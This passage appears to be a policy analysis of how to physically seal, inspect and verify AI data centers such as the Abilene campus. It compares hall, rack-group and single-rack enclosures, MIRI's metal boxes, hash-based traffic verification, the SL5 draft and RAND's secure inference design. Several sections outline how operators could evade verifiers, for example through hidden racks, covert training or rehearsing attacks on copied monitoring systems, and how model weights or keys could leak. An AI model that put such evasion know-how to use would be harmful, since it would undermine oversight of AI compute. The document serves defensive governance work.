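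Permanent inspectors at every site may be unnecessary. The IAEA reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. At the 2023 level of field work, that averages 11 inspector days per location per year. Giving the 99 AI data centers the same attention would take about 1,100 inspector days, less than a tenth of the IAEA's current field work. At Abilene, however, a single inspector spending ten minutes on each opening a person could fit through would need at least a week to look at them all once, and would have almost no time left for the racks.

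A compromise is to put resident inspectors at the largest sites and make surprise visits to the rest. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list have 28 per cent of the total IT power. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock at each of them would take about 5,500 inspector-days a year, or 38 per cent of what the IAEA does now. A new agency could plausibly build up to that within a few years. The other 94 sites have most of the computing power, so this approach would work best if the agreement covered only training runs that need a very large site.

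### People and contractors

An owner can raise a few billion dollars much faster than it can find the builders and watchers it needs. Plante Moran says the citizenship and clearance rules for SCIF builders limit the choice of contractors and affect prices. Abilene would need 630 watchers even in the low case. Clearances take about eight months on average, so a project that started recruiting watchers when construction began would have none ready when the foundations were built.

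An AI company would compete with defence companies for the same contractors. Area Development reported in early 2025 that defence companies had until the end of that year to plan how they would comply with updated SCIF rules, and would generally have four to five years to carry out those plans, so this work will continue until about 2029 or 2030. A single campus of 3.88 million square feet is equivalent to more than 500 of the Corps' example rooms. An AI company could outbid the defence companies, but some of its skilled crews would come from their projects, and prices would rise for everyone.

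Some of the equipment also still has to be designed. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can protect a model even when an attacker controls the surrounding computer or has physical access to the hardware. They say chipmakers need years to develop such features, and advise AI companies to get involved during chip design. Seals and cameras are simpler, but 33,000 tamper-resistant cameras would be 24 times as many as the IAEA maintains worldwide, and a verifier would also need time to test them.

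The low estimate therefore applies to an owner who starts early. Spending more can shorten some of the waiting, for example by hiring people who already have clearances or running several inspection teams at once, but it can't produce a thousand experienced inspectors in six months.

### Retrofitting a running campus

Thiergart and colleagues say that facility construction has to be planned years in advance and that these capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent". They want AI companies to be able to reach the standard by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. That goal makes sense only if most of the walls, shielding and doors are already in place by then.

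Strategic Solutions Unlimited, a company that sells SCIFs, says that fitting out an existing building is typically the cheapest way to get one. For a small room, an agency can move 50 office workers to another floor while builders put up new walls. But about 700 racks connected to power and liquid cooling are much harder to move, and builders can't safely install shielding above them while they run, because of the dust and the risk to pipes and cables.

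If a retrofit closed each of the eight Abilene buildings for six months, idle computers would cost the owner $300 million per building, or $2.4 billion in total. The owner would also have to pay for the work and for removing whatever is in the way. Closing all eight buildings at once would finish the job in six months but leave the owner without the campus during that time. Closing them one at a time would take four years, which would miss the SL5 deadline even if the work started now.

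Retrofitting would cost less when the owner replaces a generation of computers, because the halls are partly empty then anyway. Abilene's first building was running by September 2025, so if its computers last five years, the owner would replace them around 2030. Waiting until then would save most of the $2.4 billion, but the owner would have to operate without the full seal in the meantime. Anything the original builders hid in the structure would also still be there unless someone searched for it.

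An owner building a new campus can prepare for sealing without paying for all of it at once. It could extend the hall walls to the true roof, bring pipes and cables in at a few grouped points, leave space for double doors, install empty conduits for cameras, and photograph what is inside the walls before closing them up. Most of these steps are cheap while the drawings can still change. If the owner later decides to seal the halls, it would still need shielding, sensors and vetted staff, but it would have a clear record of what it was sealing.

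Thiergart and colleagues would apply only some of the SCIF rules, which could reduce the work. The choice of rules would depend on whether the owner is worried only about theft of models and encryption keys or also about sabotage and theft of research methods. IFP's proposal suggests studying which existing government and commercial sites could be retrofitted, and building small pilot facilities first. The pilots would run trained models but not train new ones, and could be used in an emergency to house a model that turned out to be dangerous. A pilot would also provide the first real prices for a sealed data hall, which would be more useful than any estimate based on offices.

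## Would sealing halls, groups of racks or single racks solve the problem?

The computers take up very little of a campus. Each Abilene building holds about 694 racks, each with 72 GPUs (the Nvidia chips that do the AI calculations). At half a square metre apiece, the racks cover about 347 square metres, less than 1 per cent of the building's 45,000 square metres of floor. The racks from all eight buildings would fit on half a football pitch.

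An owner or verifier who sealed only the racks would leave the roof drains, fire exits, chillers and most of the builders outside the boundary. The Foundation for American Innovation describes AI training sites as an unprecedented concentration of value, and most of that value is in the racks and the data they process.

Nobody could build a boundary quite that small, because the figure leaves out the aisles where technicians work, the network and storage racks, and the pumps and heat exchangers that serve the racks. A design by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) gives a more realistic figure. It encloses eight racks at a time and uses about 68 square metres of sheet metal. A box 5.5 metres long, 3.5 metres wide and 2.7 metres high has about that much wall and roof, and its floor is 19 square metres. The 87 boxes needed for an Abilene building would cover 3.7 per cent of its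 floor. Enclosing network and storage racks would add to this, but the total would still be small.

### Denser racks

Computing equipment is becoming a smaller part of the campus. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* puts Blackwell racks, the kind at Abilene, at up to about 120 kW each, and reports that Nvidia plans racks of up to 600 kW for the second half of 2027. At those maximums, a gigawatt of IT power would supply about 8,300 Blackwell racks or 1,700 of the planned ones, but the chillers and substations would have to serve the same gigawatt in both cases.

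The 600 kW figure dates from 2025. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about AI hardware, notes that Nvidia did not repeat the figure when it showed a revised design in 2026. The new racks may also each take up more than half a square metre of floor, so the total area could fall less sharply than the number of racks.

Denser racks make it cheaper to seal small groups of racks or single racks, but they also make each hidden rack more important. One per cent of Abilene's racks is 56 today, but about 11 racks at 600 kW each would draw the same power. Lockwood describes the revised design as having 36 trays with four GPU sockets each, so one rack would hold 144 GPUs instead of 72. The chips are improving as well. NVIDIA claims that its Vera Rubin racks, now in full production with 72 GPUs each, can train a model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell needs. If that is right, hiding one Vera Rubin rack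 would gain an operator about as much as hiding four Blackwell racks.

### Hall, group or rack

The table compares three possible boundaries at Abilene. It assumes that halls take up half of each building's floor, that power feeders do not branch before they reach a hall, and that technicians open each rack once a month.

| | Data hall | Eight-rack group | Single rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the campus | 32 | 694 | about 5,600 |
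| Floor inside each | about 5,600 m² | about 19 m² | 0.5 m² |
| Share of all building floor | 50% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| GPUs inside each | 12,500 | 576 | 72 |
| Power cables crossing the boundaries, whole campus | about 100 to 400 | about 44,000 | about 44,000 |
| Average time between repairs inside | 4 hours | 4 days | 1 month |
| What could still happen unseen | Moving and rewiring racks, training on up to 12,500 GPUs | Swapping parts, training on up to 576 GPUs | Swapping parts, small jobs on 72 GPUs |

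Smaller boundaries stay closed for longer. At an assumed rate of one repair per rack per month, a hall with 174 racks needs a repair about every four hours, so a seal on its main door would be useless. A single rack stays shut for a month on average, which is long enough for a seal to be worth checking. If technicians open each rack only twice a year, a group of racks stays closed for about three weeks and a hall for about a day.

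Sealing groups of racks or single racks would create far more crossings than sealing halls. MIRI counts 64 power cables for each group of eight racks, so about 44,000 cables would cross the enclosure walls at Abilene, at least a hundred times as many as cross the hall walls. Sealing single racks instead of groups would not add power crossings, since each rack already has eight cables of its own, but it would add cooling crossings. If every enclosure has one pipe in and one out, the campus would need about 1,400 pipe crossings for groups and 11,000 for single racks. With single racks, the data cables between neighbouring racks would also cross enclosure walls.

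A group of eight racks therefore looks like a reasonable compromise for today's equipment. With 600 kW racks, the choice between sealing a group and sealing a single rack may hardly matter, because one new rack would draw as much power as five of today's.

### MIRI's metal enclosure

In May 2026, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its proposal to stop the computers from communicating except through optical fibres that a verifier monitors. Each group of eight racks stands in a box with sheet metal on at least five sides and doors for technicians. Cables, water and air pass through bent ducts. Noise generators inside the box, together with the power filters, pipe breaks and sensors already mentioned, make it hard to send a hidden signal. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if somebody drilled up from a tunnel.

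The design relies on a guarded site, with fences, cameras, controlled entry and unannounced inspections. Without them, the operator could tamper with the box.

It also relies on an operator with too much to lose from being caught. According to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the same institute, such an operator is deterred when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the operator would lose ten times what it hopes to gain, any detection probability above 10 per cent is enough. An ordinary security team has a much harder job than the verifier, because a thief who fails can try again. But a government that has decided to abandon the agreement no longer cares about being caught, and the enclosures could then only give warning.

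The last assumption is that small leaks are acceptable. MIRI would tolerate a few thousand bits per second, since sending out a 70-billion-parameter model, modest by current standards, would take more than three years at 5 kilobits per second. This is a sensible compromise for a verifier looking for secret training runs but a bad one for an owner, because a 256-bit encryption key could leak at that rate in a twentieth of a second.

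### What the enclosures would cost

MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight racks. With about 694 racks in each of its eight buildings, Abilene would need about 694 groups, for a total of $24 million to $104 million. At MIRI's price of $4 million per rack, that is 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the cost of the computers. If network and storage racks add 50 per cent more groups, the total rises to between $36 million and $156 million.

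The raw steel for one box would cost only $310 to $445. The power filters probably cost the most, and their price is hard to estimate because manufacturers now make most of them by hand, to order. MIRI assumes mass production for AI sites worldwide, so boxes for the first campus would probably cost more. Changes in power supply could reduce the number of filters. NVIDIA is working with suppliers on data centers that distribute power as 800-volt direct current, which should need less cable.

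The estimate excludes guards and inspectors. Once those are included, MIRI does not expect the enclosure materials to be the main expense. In the most thorough inspections, taking apart ten racks to look for hidden parts could destroy $40 million of equipment, more than the low estimate for all the enclosures. Even if every teardown found any hidden parts in the rack, inspecting ten racks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one only if the operator had altered at least a quarter of all the racks.

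Installation would also take computers out of service. Each idle rack at Abilene loses about $98 an hour, so if fitting each enclosure stopped its racks for a week, the campus would lose about $91 million. That is far less than the $2.4 billion cost of closing each building for six months, though stopping one group of racks could hold up a much larger training run. With 30 crews each fitting one enclosure a week, the work would take about 23 weeks. Cankaya wants a system that can be deployed within weeks or months, at less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. The enclosures might meet both goals, but nobody has installed one in a working hall, where pipes and cables may already occupy the space.

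All of these figures come from, or build on, a three-week desk study. MIRI has not tested a prototype and expects that the parties to an agreement would want to build and attack one first. That test would be well worth the money, since a single enclosure costs less than one rack. Until it is done, the estimate is a poor basis for a treaty.

### What happens inside a closed box

An intact enclosure does not show what the computers inside are calculating. Cankaya's plan for finding out has several steps:

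1. A device on the fibre copies the traffic and computes hashes from it. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to enter the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility.
4. Each party's machines there repeat the calculation and check that it gives the recorded output. They then check whether the work was allowed.
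5. The machines compare their verdicts, and only a result in a format both parties agreed on beforehand leaves the room.

The plan needs the enclosure because monitoring the fibres would be pointless if the operator could use another route. The 576 GPUs in a group could still exchange data freely with each other. Cankaya leaves the two parties to negotiate the size of the sealed unit, including whether 576 GPUs is too many.

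A simpler option is to restrict the traffic without reading it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest giving a group of perhaps 128 chips fast connections to each other but very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers but not the updates that chips exchange during training. At Abilene, 128 chips would be slightly less than two racks. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring, and the verifier would not have to see the operator's code.

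Both methods produce anomalies that somebody has to explain. Cankaya points out that a hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software mistake or a cosmic ray, and that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. If each of Abilene's 694 enclosures produced one unexplained alarm a year, the verifier would have about two a day. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms first, and to agree on how investigations proceed and end.

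### Training needs many groups at once

Small enclosures are best suited to inference, which means running a trained model. MIRI says that one modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest models, so a group of eight racks can answer customers' questions largely on its own. Even at thousands of tokens (word fragments) per second for each GPU, the group would need a connection of only a few gigabits per second. Operators often have some groups process the questions and others generate the answers, which requires faster links, but they could probably have each enclosure do both.

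Training a large model is much harder to fit into small enclosures, because thousands of GPUs have to combine their updates repeatedly and most of that traffic would cross enclosure walls. MIRI's strictest method would convert every outgoing light signal to electricity and back, to remove anything hidden in the light. For training, this requires hundreds of converters per group, which MIRI estimates would cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' price. Even 1 per cent would be $320,000 per group, or about $220 million at Abilene, more than twice the high estimate for the enclosures.

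The traffic is also harder to check. Cankaya prefers to monitor the ordinary network that carries questions and answers, because the links used in training carry far more data and are sensitive to delay. The data on the training links is also mostly long lists of numbers, which mean little without a record of what the computers were doing.

Researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. A speed limit that prevents this today may be too loose in a few years, so the verifier would have to be able to lower it.

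Abilene's designers instead connected all the chips in a building to a single network. Dividing the building into 87 enclosures would make sense for an agreement that allows only inference. If the agreement allows some large training runs, the hall or the whole building is probably the better boundary, because most of the fast connections would stay inside it.

### Leaving broken racks until later

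If each rack at Abilene needed attention once a month, technicians would open enclosures about 190 times a day. Each visit would give a technician a chance to add a part, and the verifier would have to establish that nothing apart from the repair had changed.

An operator could open each enclosure on a fixed date and leave broken equipment switched off until then. If faults occur at random at a rate of λ per month and repairs happen every T months, the average share of time that racks work is (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). With monthly repairs and one fault a month, racks work 63 per cent of the time, so the owner loses more than a third of its computing. With monthly repairs and one fault every six months, the owner loses about 8 per cent.

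At Abilene, where the equipment loses $4.8 billion of value a year, these losses would come to about $1.8 billion and $380 million. The real figures should be lower because many faults stop only part of a rack, and an operator could install spares. Even so, waiting is likely to cost more than sending an inspector with every repair crew. Waiting makes sense only for a small site where security matters much more than output.

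### How the SL5 draft draws its boundaries

The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues also puts its strictest rules around the computers that hold the models. It has two main boundaries.

The outer one is the "Red Zone", a hardened area built to some of the SCIF rules. Any computer with a network path to protected information must be in a Red Zone. Red Zones can span several facilities, including distant offices, and no part of their network connects to the outside world. Fences and guarded buildings around a zone provide earlier chances to detect an intruder.

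This network contains "Weight Enclaves", which hold the systems with direct access to protected models. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and its computers may run only tested and signed software. Racks that process the models need shielded enclosures that meet a US National Security Agency specification. MIRI rejected that level of shielding for its own design because air, power and fibre connections make it difficult to achieve around AI racks. MIRI's design can use a cheaper enclosure because it tolerates small leaks, which SL5's owners would not accept.

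In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the strict boundary should isolate a rack, a room or a building. They also leave open how much shielding the racks need and how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several zones share.

For training, the enclave would probably have to be very large. Enclaves are not allowed to have a direct network connection to each other, and large transfers must travel on encrypted drives. A run that uses all 400,000 GPUs at Abilene would therefore need all eight buildings in one enclave. The draft does not specify whether a campus counts as a single facility, though it requires alarmed, hardened conduits for connections between buildings. If each building were a separate facility, no run whose GPUs communicate constantly could use more than 50,000 GPUs.

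The rule that two fully vetted people must always be present in a Red Zone also makes small zones hard to staff. At five full-time staff per post, keeping a pair in each of Abilene's 32 halls would take 320 people. If every eight-rack enclosure were its own zone, the operator would need nearly 7,000, about as many people as built the campus. An operator would therefore have to treat the hall as the zone and the enclosures as an extra layer within it.

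SL5's most useful idea for a small boundary is a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Shielding does not prevent theft through the authorised fibre. At 5 gigabits per second, which MIRI would consider normal for a group serving customers, an attacker could copy out a one-terabyte model in 27 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues would cap the outgoing rate in hardware so that theft takes impractically long even if nobody notices it.

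The draft does not set the cap. A cap of about 254 kilobits per second would make stealing one terabyte take a year. At four bytes per token, that allows about 8,000 tokens per second, which a handful of GPUs could produce. An enclave with such a limit could not serve the public on a large scale. This matters less for the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, an AI company whose models do research internally, because most of what the models write can stay inside the enclave.

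A verifier could not simply rely on an SL5 facility, because the company's own security chief or site security manager would certify it. Thiergart and colleagues ask how much assurance this provides. The draft also prohibits cameras and microphones in Red Zones. This rule appears under video conferencing and similar equipment, but read literally, it would also prohibit a verifier's cameras.

### RAND's inference data center

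RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built site designed to protect AI models from the most capable governments. The site would run trained models but not train new ones. Its design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with data diodes (hardware that lets data pass in only one direction), and uses mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components.

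RAND accepts large restrictions in return. Connections are limited, the software is fixed, and few people can get near the machines. It says these limits make the design unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also says operators could build such sites today with proven technology, but its next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the claim still needs a practical test.

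*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a presentation with a RAND co-author, describes what looks like the same approach. Comer and Young started from the losses the owner wants to prevent and removed every process and feature the site could do without. The resulting data center tolerates delays and interruptions, runs fixed software without a network, accepts few physical inputs and has hardly any staff on site. They think adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited upside.

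This makes a data center much more like a reactor, so the older sealing methods should work well there. But a commercial campus earns its money from constant connections, frequent software changes and quick repairs, and its owner is unlikely to give these up for more than a small part of the site.

Sealing part of a campus could still be valuable. An owner might keep its most capable model in a few sealed groups of racks for government work and run less sensitive models in the ordinary halls. Sealing would protect only the copy inside, so the owner would also have to secure the place where it trained the model and every other place that holds a copy.

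### A strict boundary inside a lighter one

Even a very good inner boundary needs another one around it, because an attacker who can spend a night undisturbed beside an enclosure is much more likely to defeat it than one who has five minutes. Cankaya expects seals and similar devices to help but would never rely on them alone, and wants continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, everyone who enters the data center and the equipment they touch.

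At Abilene, a layered scheme could look like this:

| Layer | Main purpose | Who crosses it | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site fence | Keep strangers out and delay an attack | Builders, drivers, plant crews and all staff | Guards, badges and vehicle checks |
| Hall or building | Know which computers are inside | Vetted technicians and inspectors | Solid walls, cameras, power meters and counts of racks in and out |
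| Eight-rack enclosure | Control how the computers communicate | Repair crews in pairs | Metal box, filters, monitored fibres and seals |

The outer layers can be lighter because the enclosures provide some of the protection. If the enclosures stop unwanted signals, the owner may not need radio shielding around whole buildings, which would add about $1.25 billion to the cost at Abilene. As at Y-12, much of the benefit is that fewer people have to meet the strictest rules. However, MIRI's enclosures would not meet the SL5 draft's shielding requirements, so an owner worried about a foreign intelligence service couldn't count on the full saving.

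The layers also share weaknesses, since one contractor or corrupt technician might have access to several of them. Cankaya adds that a government could build a copy of the verification system and practise defeating it in secret. With 694 enclosures of the same design, an attack that works on the copy would probably work on all of them. Random inspections help because the attacker cannot predict which enclosures the inspectors will open.

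The outer layers can be lighter for an owner guarding against theft than for a verifier checking whether the operator is cheating. A thief has to get data out of particular machines, so an owner can reasonably concentrate its money on protecting those machines and the storage racks that hold saved copies of the models. A cheating operator can leave the sealed racks alone and install undeclared ones elsewhere in the building, and even perfect enclosures around the other 694 groups would not detect them. A verifier therefore needs strong evidence at the hall doors, the loading docks and the power supply, even if it never seals the walls. It also needs the enclosures, or something equally good, if the agreement restricts what the computers do and not just how many there are.
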